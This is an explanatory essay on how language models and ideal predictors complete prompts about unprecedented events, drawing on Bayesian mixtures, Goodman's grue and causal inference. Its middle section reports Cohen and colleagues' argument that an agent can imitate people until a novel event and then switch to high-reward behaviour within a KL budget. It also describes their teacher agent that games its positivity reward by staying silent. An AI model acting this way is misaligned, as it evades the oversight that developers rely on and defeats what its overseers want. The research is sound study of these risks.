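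Golowich and colleagues then used these relations to write continuations. For 50 target prompts from Wikipedia, they combined the model's outputs on other prompts and generated 15 tokens at a time without having the model continue the target. This worked to some extent even when the other prompts were nonsense made of shuffled tokens. The resulting predictions were closer to the model's own than those of the same model partway through training.

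This is good evidence that a model's answers to different prompts are related, but it doesn't show that common prompts determine the answers to rare ones. To find the right weights for a target, the researchers had to query the model on the target itself, followed by various other texts. If a table has rank d, then d numbers describe the model's behaviour after any prompt. That leaves far less room for arbitrary predictions than a separate rule for each prompt would, but something still has to set those numbers for a prompt unlike any in training.

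A model's predictions after a rare prompt depend partly on chance. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared language models of the same design whose training differed only in the random seed, which determines such things as the starting parameters. The models disagreed, and making them larger reduced the disagreement slowly. Ten times as many parameters removed between about 17 and 37 per cent of it, depending on the model family. Disagreement was greater on specialised material such as chess games, chemical notation and formal proofs. Two models that shared the first half of their training disagreed about 63 per cent less than models trained separately from the start.

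None of these tests used near-zero prompts, but they suggest that we can look for predictions the data don't settle by training several models and seeing where they differ. Agreement is harder to interpret because, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out, comparing models can't reveal an error they all share. If every model treats a confirmed alien signal like the discovery of a comet, they will agree closely about what happens next just because they share the same bias.

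A low loss also does not determine which prompts a model treats as similar. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two models with very different internal representations, even though the KL divergence between their predictions is small.

### Guarantees that need more than a low loss

Recent theory narrows the gap by adding assumptions or a different kind of access to the true probabilities. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) prove that an algorithm can efficiently learn any distribution whose table of scores is close enough to low-rank, provided it can query the true next-token probabilities after any text it chooses. Someone copying an existing language model can make such queries. But when a model is trained on human writing, nobody can look up the true probabilities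 for what follows a confirmed alien signal.

Without the queries, low rank isn't enough for efficient learning, because even distributions of rank 2 can encode noisy parity, which researchers widely believe is too hard to learn efficiently from samples alone. The theorem also requires the approximation to improve much faster with rank than it does in the one model that Golowich and colleagues measured for this purpose. Both the assumption and the conclusion concern averages over texts, so the learned copy can still be wrong after a rare prompt.

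Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, consider pairs of models that make identical predictions for every prompt in the training data. Extrapolation uncertainty is the most that any such pair can disagree about a prompt within a given distance of the data. To reduce it, they randomly change each prompt, for example by inserting synonyms, and have the model predict the next token from the changed version, both in training and in use. Similar prompts often turn into the same changed version, so models that agree on one prompt can't disagree too much on a similar one.

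This helped in small experiments. With OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, it raised a score for resemblance to human writing from 0.44 to 0.56 on web text unlike the Wikipedia articles used in training.

The guarantee is weak unless the method changes the prompt drastically. In one version, the method replaces each recent token with a random one with probability β. If a new prompt differs from a training prompt by k tokens, two models that agree on the training data can differ by at most 2(1 − β)k in the probability they give to any event. Since probabilities can't differ by more than 1, the limit is informative for a single changed token only when β is above 1/2. For five changed tokens, β has to be above 0.9, which leaves few of the recent tokens intact.

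Cen and colleagues also prove that the disagreement disappears if the random changes make every new prompt indistinguishable from some training prompt. This guarantees that the models agree, but they can all be wrong. For example, if the method treats "confirmed" as a variant of "possible", every model will continue the report of a confirmed signal with the usual checks and discovery of interference.

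## Why data cannot rule out theories that differ only after a new event

The models in the previous section had limited data and some loss left over, but even a perfect learner with unlimited data would share some of their problems. The standard theoretical model of such a learner is a Bayesian mixture, which assigns weights to many theories and shifts weight towards those that predict best. If two theories differ only after an event that has never happened, no amount of earlier data can change their relative weights.

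### Predicting with many theories at once

Each theory ν in a Bayesian mixture assigns a probability ν(x) to every possible sequence of observations x. Each also starts with a positive weight w(ν), and the weights add up to 1. The mixture's own probability for a sequence is the weighted average

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) × ν(x).

After x, the weight of ν becomes w(ν) × ν(x)/ξ(x), so theories that gave x a high probability gain weight and the others lose it. If two theories gave x the same probability, their weights change by the same factor, and the ratio between them does not change.

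In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture of every theory that a computer program can express, with more weight for shorter programs. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives each theory the weight 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each extra bit halves the weight. The paper also reaches essentially the same predictor without assuming any preference for simplicity. This version gives a string x the probability that a universal computer, fed random bits as its program, produces output beginning with x. A particular ten-bit program occurs with probability 2⁻¹⁰ and a twenty-bit one with probability 2⁻²⁰, so short programs account for most of the total.

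If the true theory μ is in the mixture, then ξ(x) is at least w(μ) × μ(x), because the other terms in the sum can't be negative. Taking logarithms of both sides shows that the mixture's total extra surprise on x, compared with the truth, is at most ln(1/w(μ)) nats. For a true theory with a 1,000-bit program, this is 693 nats, however long the sequence is. The mixture's predictions must therefore approach the true probabilities. For sequences with no randomness, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) bounds the total number of wrong predictions at about 1.4 per bit of the program that generates the sequence.

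On a history that the true process can't produce, μ(x) is zero, so the inequality reduces to ξ(x) ≥ 0, which guarantees nothing. After an event that is merely improbable, part of the guarantee still holds. Starting the same calculation just after the event shows that the expected extra surprise from then on is at most ln(1/w), where w is now the true theory's weight at that point. The limit is 0.7 nats if that weight is 1/2 and 13.8 nats if it is one in a million. This is much better than the ε/P(b) bound for an arbitrary model with a low loss, but earlier data may not have raised the true theory's weight relative to its rivals.

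### When opinions merge

Let Q be the process that generates the data and P the beliefs of someone who observes them. Suppose every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q, a condition called absolute continuity. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, as data accumulate, P and Q then come to agree about all future events at once, however far ahead. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) show in *Merging and Testing Opinions* that this condition is essentially necessary too.

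QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* follows two people who watch the same coin, which lands heads 65 per cent of the time. At first, one gives heads a probability of 1/9 and the other 8/9. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for the next toss differ by about one percentage point, and their largest disagreement about any future event has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. This largest disagreement shrinks more slowly because some events, such as the long-run share of heads exceeding 64 per cent, are sensitive to small differences of opinion. Both people gave a bias of exactly 0.65 probability zero, so the theorem doesn't cover this coin, and QuantEcon relies on a different one.

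Blackwell and Dubins proved agreement only with probability 1 under Q, which means along sequences that the true process produces. If Q never produces a confirmed alien signal, the predictions of P and Q about what would follow one can differ forever. If Q produces such signals very rarely, the predictions can be close overall and still differ completely about what follows one.

Pomatto and colleagues also describe opinions that never merge even though the condition holds. These opinions violate countable additivity, as the whole-number lottery did. Without it, two opinions can give the same probability to every finite stretch of data but different probabilities to claims about the infinite future. Someone who gives each opinion half her confidence will never favour either, because any data she could see support both equally.

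### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave this problem its best-known form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing "grue" if it is examined before some future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two theories disagree about the color of any emerald first examined after that date.

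Goodman argued that "grue" cannot be rejected just because its definition mentions a date. He added a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise". Which theory seems to contain an arbitrary switch therefore depends on the words one starts with.

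A grue-like theory can change its prediction after an event instead of a date. One theory might be that the public takes scientific news calmly. A rival theory is that the public stays calm until astronomers confirm an alien signal, and panics at scientific news from then on. Every news story so far fits both theories.

### The price of a twin

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, worked out how much weight a Solomonoff mixture leaves on theories of this kind. Their paper is about reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose actions that earn a high score, or reward. Because the score is usually an imperfect measure of what people want, developers often penalise the system for moving too far, in KL divergence, from a base model that imitates people. They hope that a system close to the base model won't do anything that people wouldn't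 do.

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Suppose people never take a certain action, and an imitator takes it with probability 0.001. People's divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the imitator is a good model of them. A system that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from people, because it sometimes takes the action they never take.

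Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns the moment when an unprecedented event E happens. Their example of an event is an action that will probably send an email to the White House. The proof constructs a twin for every theory in the mixture:

1. Take any theory ν about how people act. Its twin runs the same program as ν until E happens. After that, it searches for actions that earn more than some target score, and takes them.
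2. The twin's program is longer than ν's. It needs a description of E, a description of the scoring rule, a number that sets the target, and some code for the search and the switch. Call the total D bits.
3. The twin therefore starts with at least 2⁻ᴰ times the weight of ν.
4. Before E, the twin and ν make identical predictions, so the data can't change this ratio.
5. Every theory has such a twin, and the weights of all the theories add up to 1. When E happens for the first time, the twins together have at least 2⁻ᴰ of the weight.

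All the twins do the same thing after E. The imitator must therefore give their behaviour at least 2⁻ᴰ times the probability that a twin gives it, and the KL divergence of this high-scoring behaviour from the imitator is at most D × ln 2 nats. (The published theorem divides by log 2 where the proof supports multiplying, so its bound is correct but looser than it needs to be.)

If D is 20, the imitator behaves like a twin at least about once in every million times that E first happens, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. A system that always behaves like a twin has a total divergence of at most 13.9 nats over everything it does after E, however long it runs. Over 10,000 actions, that averages at most about 0.0014 nats per action.

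The penalty stays fixed because the mixture keeps updating. If each of the twin's actions has probability 1/2 under the ordinary theories and 1 under the twin, each action doubles the twin's weight relative to the others. Starting from odds of about a million to one against the twin, the odds are even after 20 actions and about 1,000 to 1 in its favour after 30. By then the imitator predicts that the behaviour will continue.

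A real D would be much larger than 20. The code for a search takes up space, and so might the number that sets the target. That number depends on the probability the mixture gave to the whole history, though Cohen and colleagues note that one can choose the target to make it simple. But even if D were 1,000, the total divergence would be 693 nats, or 0.07 nats per action over 10,000 actions. A developer who watches only the average divergence per action could easily miss that.

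A weight of one in a million on the twins is usually harmless to someone who only wants predictions, but it is a serious problem if a twin is right. Suppose people would respond to a confirmed alien signal differently from how they responded to any earlier news, and the theory that describes this takes 20 extra bits to specify. A mixture updated on events as they happened would have at most about 20 bits of extra surprise before its weight shifted to that theory. But a user who asks for a completion provides no such feedback, so the mixture would describe an ordinary reaction about 999,999 times in a million.

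### New events never run out

The amount of training data doesn't appear in Theorem 1. More data can help only if the simple events have already occurred, so that the ones still to come take more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues' Proposition 2 shows that, in any environment, the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, even log log log *t*, where *t* is time.

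The proof uses an ordinary event, the arrival of time step T. Each such arrival is new, and describing it takes about as many bits as describing the number T. Some huge numbers have short descriptions. A typical number near 10¹³ takes about 43 bits to write out, but 10¹³ itself takes only about 4 bits for the exponent 13, plus a fixed overhead. A system at step 10¹² therefore has a simple new event coming at step 10¹³. For a system at step 10²⁴, the next power of ten, 10²⁵, takes only about one more bit to describe.

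The simplest events may lie far beyond any system's lifetime, so the proposition overstates what a real system could use. But simple events also come up fairly soon, as the powers of ten show. A twin only has to recognise the event, so nothing interesting needs to happen at step 10¹³. A system could exploit such an event by imitating people perfectly until it occurs, which adds no KL divergence and so leaves the whole budget for afterwards.

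Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest unprecedented event in someone's last month with the simplest one in their second month of life. They also mention self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. Similarly, as a training corpus grows, it includes precedents for more kinds of event, but a prompt reporting that astronomers have confirmed an alien signal needs no more words than before.

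### A teacher who stops talking

Nobody can run a Solomonoff mixture, so Cohen and colleagues tested parts of their argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and was also the imitator that the agent had to stay close to. Another model rewarded the agent with a score from 0 to 1 for how positive each reply sounded. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

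Developers usually apply a fixed penalty for divergence at each token. When Cohen and colleagues tried this, agents that found a rewarding strategy kept using it despite the penalty. So they designed an agent with a KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

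With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silent turns are so short that many fit into one conversation. The teacher even switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. It used most of the nats at the start, because after a few silent turns Mixtral also predicted silence, and continuing needed almost no more. With 10 nats, the teacher couldn't force silence completely, but it used nearly all of them moving towards it.

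Cohen and colleagues also trained agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budget, which halved the divergence allowed per token. The teacher still left turns empty about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more often with 20, because a longer conversation leaves more time after the switch to silence.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts.

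| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% against 88.7% | 4.0% against 96.0% |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% against 84.7% | 29.0% against 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% against 82.3% | 14.3% against 85.7% |

A budget of 10 nats is enough for the agent to always do something that the base model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent differs more from real teachers than from Mixtral's imitation of them. They didn't count such conversations, though, so this is a guess.

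Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment left out one step of the theory. They argue that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are simple because a short program can search for them. Silence is simple for a different reason, so it doesn't test this argument. The conversation also contained no unprecedented event, so only the proof supports the claim that earlier data can't remove the twins. The results are good evidence that an optimiser can find simple behaviour to which an imitator gives a low probability, and then make it permanent.

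### Prompts the source could never produce

In Theorem 1, E can be an event that people might one day encounter. Mészáros and colleagues consider the more extreme case of a zero-probability prompt and ask how a rational predictor should complete it. In their story, Bob has a language model, and his enemy Charlie alters one of its texts into something the model could never have written. Alice, who has seen many of the model's ordinary texts, must predict how the model will continue Charlie's version.

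Solomonoff's original mixture never meets a zero-probability prompt, since it gives every computable sequence some weight. But it reads only one long sequence, so Alice would have to join the ordinary texts and Charlie's prompt together and treat them as the output of a single process. Mészáros and colleagues separate the two. Alice uses the ordinary texts to weight her theories about the model, and then asks each theory what follows the prompt:

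P(next token | prompt, data) = Σ α(pᵢ | data) × pᵢ(next token | prompt)

Here pᵢ is a theory, and α(pᵢ | data) is its weight given the training data, proportional to its prior weight times the probability of those data under pᵢ. The prompt doesn't change the weights, because Charlie's tampering is no evidence about how Bob's model works.

Two theories can assign the same probability to every whole text but different probabilities to what follows an impossible prompt. No data can distinguish such theories. To capture this difference, each theory has to be a list of conditional probabilities, much as in Popper's system.

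The prior weights therefore determine the answer even with unlimited data. Suppose one theory completes "abaa" by making the numbers of a's and b's equal, while another adds only a's and needs a program three bits longer. If these are the only two theories that fit the data, Alice should give the first a probability of 8/9, whether she has seen a thousand training strings or a trillion.

Mészáros and colleagues chose weights of 2⁻ᴷ so that simple rules would carry over to impossible prompts, and they found signs of a similar tendency in a small transformer. Favoring simple rules is a reasonable standard, but it is a choice. With ordinary sequences, Solomonoff's mixture converges to the truth whatever positive weights it starts with, so the effect of a poor choice fades. After an impossible prompt, the data contain no truth for it to converge to, so its predictions continue to depend on the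 weights chosen.

### How much a preference for simplicity can settle

Solomonoff's mixture is uncomputable because it sums over infinitely many programs, and no general method can identify all the ones that never finish. A computer can approximate the sum from below but cannot determine how close it is. Cohen and colleagues accept that this makes the mixture an unrealistic learning algorithm, but they defend it as a model of very careful and open-minded reasoning. They argue that if it goes wrong, increasingly careful real systems may too.

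The argument about twins also applies to much simpler mixtures than Solomonoff's, however. A mixture of two theories, one of them the twin of the other, is easy to compute and has the same problem. The more serious doubt is whether a neural network resembles a mixture at all, since training produces a single set of parameters rather than a weighted list of theories. The network might give a twin's behaviour far less than 2⁻ᴰ of the probability, or it might itself behave like a twin. We therefore can't use the theorem to work out how likely a real language model is to change its behaviour after a new event.

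We could also leave twins out of the mixture. Rathmanner and Hutter generally advise using the smallest set of theories that contains the true one. But the world contains abrupt switches. Someone who has only seen water above freezing has no evidence that it turns solid at 0°C. A mixture without any theory that includes such a switch could not learn about ice, even from data that included it.

Another objection, which is largely right, is that a simplicity prior already gives little weight to theories with arbitrary switches. With D = 20, a twin has a millionth of the weight of the theory it copies, and a mixture that predicts green emeralds will give very little weight to blue ones. The penalty may be smaller than it looks, though, because a theory detailed enough to predict newspapers probably already contains the idea of an alien signal, so its twin can refer to that idea without describing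 it from scratch.

Many rival theories don't contain an arbitrary switch. One theory might be that the public would react to a confirmed signal as it does to other discoveries in astronomy, and another that it would react as it does to news of a foreign power with unknown intentions. Both extend patterns already in the data, and their programs might differ in length by only a few bits. If the first is three bits shorter, the mixture gives it eight times the weight of the second, and data from before the signal can't correct this weighting if it is wrong.

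The lengths also depend on the programming language. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that for any string, someone could design a universal computer on which its complexity is 1. They exclude such cases by assuming a "natural" computer, one that has no bias towards particular complicated strings and that other natural computers can simulate with a short program. They admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural", and that using the most natural computer to define it would be circular.

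This does little harm to ordinary prediction, because changing the language adds only a constant to the limit on total errors. After a new event, however, that constant can determine the prediction. If each of two languages can simulate the other with a ten-bit program, a theory's length can differ by up to ten bits between them, so the gap in length between a theory and its twin can change by up to 20 bits. That is enough to cancel the penalty when D is 20. A simulator for any practical programming language is much longer than ten bits.

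## What an ideal predictor infers from an improbable text

An ideal predictor would have none of these weaknesses. It would assign every text its exact probability among the documents people write, even when the text concerns something that has never happened. Given the report of a confirmed alien signal, it would still be unlikely to describe a world in which astronomers had confirmed one, because the prompt is evidence that somebody wrote a report, and people write such reports for many reasons.

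Hubinger and colleagues compare a predictor's training data to pictures from a camera. For a language model, the "camera" is everything that happens between an event and the training set: someone writes about the event, a website publishes the text, and a company collects and filters the page. An ideal predictor works backwards from the picture to the states of the world that could have produced it, then forwards to what the camera would show next. Conditioning on the picture is called an observation conditional. We can condition on a camera showing a diamond in a vault, but not on the diamond being there, because a thief might have taken it and put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera.

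The cause that an ideal predictor infers from an improbable text depends on what else it has learned. Suppose the prompt mentions that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A predictor with little information about him might consider it most likely that he wanted to go home to his family. If it has learned from its training data that he grew up in the Bay Area, that explanation fails and an earthquake becomes more probable.

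### How strong evidence revives weak hypotheses

The physicist E. T. Jaynes analysed a report of mind-reading in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003). According to the report, Gloria Stewart made 37,100 guesses at hidden cards, each with a one-in-five chance of being right, and 9,410 were correct. Chance alone would give about 7,420 correct guesses on average, with a standard deviation of 77.

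This score is about 10¹³⁶ times more probable if she had a 25.36 per cent chance of guessing correctly each time than if she was guessing at random. If telepathy and chance were the only possibilities, telepathy would be nearly certain under almost any prior, even the odds of one in ten billion that Jaynes gave it.

Jaynes remained unconvinced because the report could have other explanations. The experimenters might have made clerical errors or left out Mrs Stewart's bad days, she might have used a hidden mirror, or someone might have invented the whole thing. He called all of these "deception" and guessed that one could think of about a hundred. Each would produce the reported score about as easily as telepathy would, and he considered each more probable than telepathy before seeing the report.

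Before the report, nobody had reason to mention a hidden mirror, because chance explained ordinary scores. The extraordinary score rules out chance and leaves the remaining hypotheses in proportion to their prior probabilities. If the deception hypotheses have a total prior of one in a million, telepathy now has a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Ten times as many guesses at the same success rate would not raise that probability, because deception can produce those too.

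Jaynes recognised that this reasoning can lead people to reject the truth. Educated people in the eighteenth century dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky until a meteorite fall at Laigle in 1803 left fragments that scientists could study. Jaynes and a colleague met similar disbelief when they reported a method that improved the resolution of certain signal measurements by orders of magnitude. Readers at first thought it more likely that the two were charlatans, but changed their minds after the pair gave away their computer programs, which let doubters test the method on their own data.

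### Weighing the alien report

The same calculation works for the signal report. Suppose a document that opens with the report's first sentence can have one of four origins. The prior weight of each origin is the probability that a randomly chosen document has that origin and opens with that sentence. These weights are invented, but their order is plausible.

| Origin | Prior weight | Posterior | After details that favour a genuine report 1,000 to 1 over every rival | After details that do so over every rival except fiction |
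|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine report | 10⁻¹² | 0.008% | 7.7% | 0.01% |
| Fiction | 10⁻⁸ | 83.3% | 76.9% | 99.97% |
| Hoax | 10⁻⁹ | 8.3% | 7.7% | 0.01% |
| Text written to test a model | 10⁻⁹ | 8.3% | 7.7% | 0.01% |

For a genuine report, the posterior is

10⁻¹² / (10⁻¹² + 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁹) = 1/12,001.

If a user generated 12,000 completions, about 10,000 would continue the text as a story, 1,000 as a hoax, 1,000 as a test and one as a genuine report. The user would also have trouble identifying that one, because a careful novelist tries to make an invented report look real.

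How strongly a detail supports the genuine reading depends on how much more common it is in genuine reports than in each rival. If a set of details is 1,000 times as common in genuine reports as in each of the three rivals, the probability of the genuine reading rises from 1 in 12,001 to 1 in 13, or about 8 per cent. A second, independent set of the same strength would raise it to about 99 per cent. But the name of a second telescope might be as common in realistic novels as in genuine reports. Even if that detail ruled out hoaxes and tests, it would raise the probability only from 1 in 12,001 to 1 in 10,001.

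Adam Jermyn applies this idea to prompts in *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022). His prompt introduces Alice, who claims to be the world's best researcher on making AI safe and then answers questions well. The text fits an Alice who is capable, one who is overconfident and got lucky, or one who is deceiving the questioner. Adding correct proofs of 132 theorems makes the lucky Alice much less probable, but does little to rule out the deceptive one, who may be just as good at mathematics.

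### The rival explanations

Hubinger and colleagues discuss several ways in which an improbable prompt could lead a predictor away from the world its user had in mind. The most obvious is that the predictor may take the prompt to be fiction, such as a joke or parody. For a prompt that announces a great discovery, they suggest adding observations that a joke would be unlikely to produce. For example, the user could add that the text was still online several days later, that it did not first appear on 1 April, that other experts had analysed it in detail, or that researchers had endorsed it with cryptographic signatures. They also propose training models on documents labelled with their true dates and web addresses, so that a user could specify a reliable source. They expect these measures to solve most of the problem.

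A future date creates a different difficulty. If a user dates the signal report 2045, she may want a forecast that accounts for better telescopes and two decades of politics. But a predictor whose training documents all come from the past may instead describe today's world as it would be if the signal had arrived, or continue an article that someone wrote today and dated 2045.

Hubinger and colleagues found weak signs of this in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. When they asked one of these models whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, it often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. But its answers were erratic. It could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a story about snow in New York in July. These were informal tests on a model that had been trained further after learning to predict text, so they provide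 little evidence about what an ideal predictor would do. Hubinger and colleagues think that training on documents in date order could teach a model to predict later ones.

The predictor may also infer that the text is a prompt written for a language model. Training data contain examples of such prompts, and if a report is strange enough, a prompt can be a more likely explanation for it than a real event. The most probable continuation could then be more of the user's instructions. One remedy is to make the prompt indistinguishable from a real document, but Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this can work reliably, because some things are much easier to check than to produce. For example, anyone who has the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number, can check them by multiplying, but finding them is extremely hard. A prompt writer can leave such things out, but their absence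 may also be evidence that the text is a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues are more hopeful about a model that continues the document as if it were real even when the text is plainly a prompt. Whether training produces such a model depends on inductive bias.

A related possibility is that the model produced the text itself. This becomes more plausible as a completion grows, because the model's own tokens make up more of its input. If the model gives this explanation most of the weight, its prediction no longer has to match anything outside the model, since any continuation it writes is a correct prediction of what it would write.

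Finally, an inconsistent prompt may describe a simulation. A video that subtly violates the laws of physics probably comes from an animated film, so an ideal predictor would continue the film. Similarly, if the signal report describes a telescope tracking a star that was below the horizon, the error is evidence that the report isn't genuine. Each detail added to rule out fiction is therefore another chance to make such a mistake. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the people a model simulates might notice that their situation is too unlikely and start to act as if they were in a simulation. They also consider the possibility that a malign AI wrote the text, which matters most for plans to obtain advanced research from such models.

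### Typing a sentence is different from finding it

The figure of 1 in 12,001 is right for a document drawn at random from everything people write, but a user chose the prompt, which changes what it is evidence of.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the difference with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A predictor trained on records of the expert will correctly learn that the opened box always contains the prize. Now someone who has no idea where the prize is opens box 1. The predictor gives the prize a probability of 1, but the correct probability is 1/2:

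P(prize in box 1 | box 1 opened) = 1

P(prize in box 1 | do(box 1 opened)) = 1/2

The "do" marks an intervention, in which someone sets a value from outside instead of letting its usual causes determine it. In the records, the location of the prize caused the expert's choice, so the choice was evidence of the location. The newcomer's choice has no such cause. Working out the second probability requires knowing what causes what. If opening a box somehow made the prize appear in it, both probabilities would be 1, although the expert's records could look exactly the same. A predictor can therefore have perfect probabilities for the records without supplying the effects of an intervention.

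A typed prompt is like the newcomer's choice. In the training documents, a report of a confirmed signal exists because of a novel, a hoax or, conceivably, a real detection. The user typed the report because she was curious, so her prompt is not evidence of any of these. Ortega and colleagues make a similar point about systems that plan by conditioning on a goal and then taking the actions they predict. Choosing the goal is an action, so a system that treats it as an observation draws false conclusions about hidden facts.

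In a conversation with a chatbot, however, they treat the user's words as ordinary observations and only the model's own words as interventions. This makes sense when a customer corrects a chatbot about what is on the menu, because the customer may have seen it, but less sense when a user invents a news report to see how a model will continue it.

Prior weights that are perfect for documents can be badly wrong for the prompts a predictor receives. In the table, 8.3 per cent of documents with this opening are tests of a model, but among people who type the sentence into a base model, the share who are testing it could be close to 100 per cent.

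Details are also weaker evidence in a prompt than in a newspaper. A newspaper's statement that five observatories have confirmed a signal is good evidence, because it is hard to get five observatories to agree on something false, but a user can type the same statement in a few seconds. Suppose she adds enough such details to rule out novels and hoaxes. Someone testing a model would supply the same details, so they don't favor a genuine report over a test. The remaining weights are 10⁻¹² for a genuine report and 10⁻⁹ for a test, so the probability that the report is genuine can't exceed 1 in 1,001, however many such details she adds.

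Treating the prompt as an intervention wouldn't give the user what she wants either. If someone slipped the sentence into tomorrow's newspaper, that wouldn't create any alien signals, and the newspaper would probably print a correction in the next edition. The user wants to know what would follow if a signal arrived, which is an intervention on the event instead of the text. Even a prompt that excluded every rival explanation wouldn't quite provide this, because a genuine report is also evidence about the past. Hubinger and colleagues point out that finding buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow would imply it was already there yesterday. Similarly, a genuine report of a signal makes it more probable that governments had already paid for larger searches, so the world it describes may differ from ours in more than the signal.

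The same confusion can arise while the model writes. If it puts a panic in the second paragraph, it conditions on the panic when writing the third. This is the correct way to sample a whole document, but a panic the model made up is no evidence of how the public would react. Ortega and colleagues show how such errors build up in a game with five slot machines, one of which pays out more often than the others. Their model imitated an expert who usually picks the best machine, but it wasn't told which machine that was. When the model treated its own earlier choices as evidence, it settled on the wrong machine in two of three 20-round runs. When it instead treated them as interventions and learned only from the payouts, it was choosing the best machine most of the time by the end of all three runs.

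The difference disappears when the fact in question is visible. It doesn't matter who opens a box if the boxes are transparent, or who typed a text if the text itself proves what it reports.

### An announcement that came true

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how the prime numbers are distributed. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, but a predictor trained before that day had good reason to continue an announcement of a proof as a mistake, a joke or fiction.

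No earlier announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had been correct. In an email dated 1 April 1997, the number theorist Enrico Bombieri (1997) described how a young physicist had proved it after six days of uninterrupted work. The email mentioned a real lecture and real mathematical techniques, along with "a mixture of anyons and morons" (anyons are a kind of particle). Six days later, the organisers of the International Congress of Mathematicians sent it to everyone who had preregistered. *April Fool's Day and the Riemann Conjecture* (Granville, 1997) explained that it was a joke. The email was more convincing because an expert had written it, even though its claim was false.

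A respected outlet could be wrong too. The mathematics blog The Aperiodical (2015) examined a BBC interview with a professor who had supposedly proved the Riemann Hypothesis, and found no sign of a valid proof. Three years later Michael Atiyah, who had won two of the highest prizes in mathematics, presented a proof that also failed. The Aperiodical's *Atiyah Riemann Hypothesis proof* (2018) explains why its writers had dismissed the first announcement at once but waited to hear the second. False claims are much more common among people in general than among mathematics professors. Even so, the writers thought Atiyah had probably not succeeded.

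Recent evidence also suggested a long wait. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had proved that at least 67.2 per cent of the relevant zeros lie where the hypothesis predicts, up from 41.6 per cent, but the company didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that expert forecasters had put the chance of AI or anyone else solving another of the Millennium problems, which include this one, by the end of the year at 10 per cent. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

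If a training set contained 100 announcements of a proof, all of them false, then adding one to the counts of true and false announcements would give the next one a 1/102 probability of being right. A predictor that relied on this estimate would have been reasonable, but wrong about Alpöge's announcement. Chatbots can make a similar mistake when they reject real news from after their training.

Unlike the others, Alpöge's announcement came with 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Mentioning Lean would not have been enough. *Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2025), a discussion on a forum for Lean users, begins with a post offering a proof that supposedly "compiles fully". Within hours, a mathematician replied that the code stated a theorem without proving it, and that the theorem wasn't the Riemann hypothesis. A revised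 version contained a theorem with a suitable name, but it proved only the statement "True".

The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified his proof based on four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, including some that outsiders wrote in different programming languages. The first three checks would have caught the errors in the 2025 post.

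A novelist or a prompt writer could describe all four checks as easily as a journalist could, so the description doesn't rule out a false announcement. But nobody can write code that passes the checks without having a proof. If a prompt included such code and the predictor could check it, the predictor could rule out every explanation on which the proof was false, no matter who had typed the code.

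This kind of evidence is harder to include in a report of an alien signal. The report could include the telescope's recordings, but a person with a computer can fabricate them. The signal would have to contain something that people can check but can't produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048, and a user who wants to simulate the report can't write that part of the prompt.

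## How smoothing fills in contexts the data never showed

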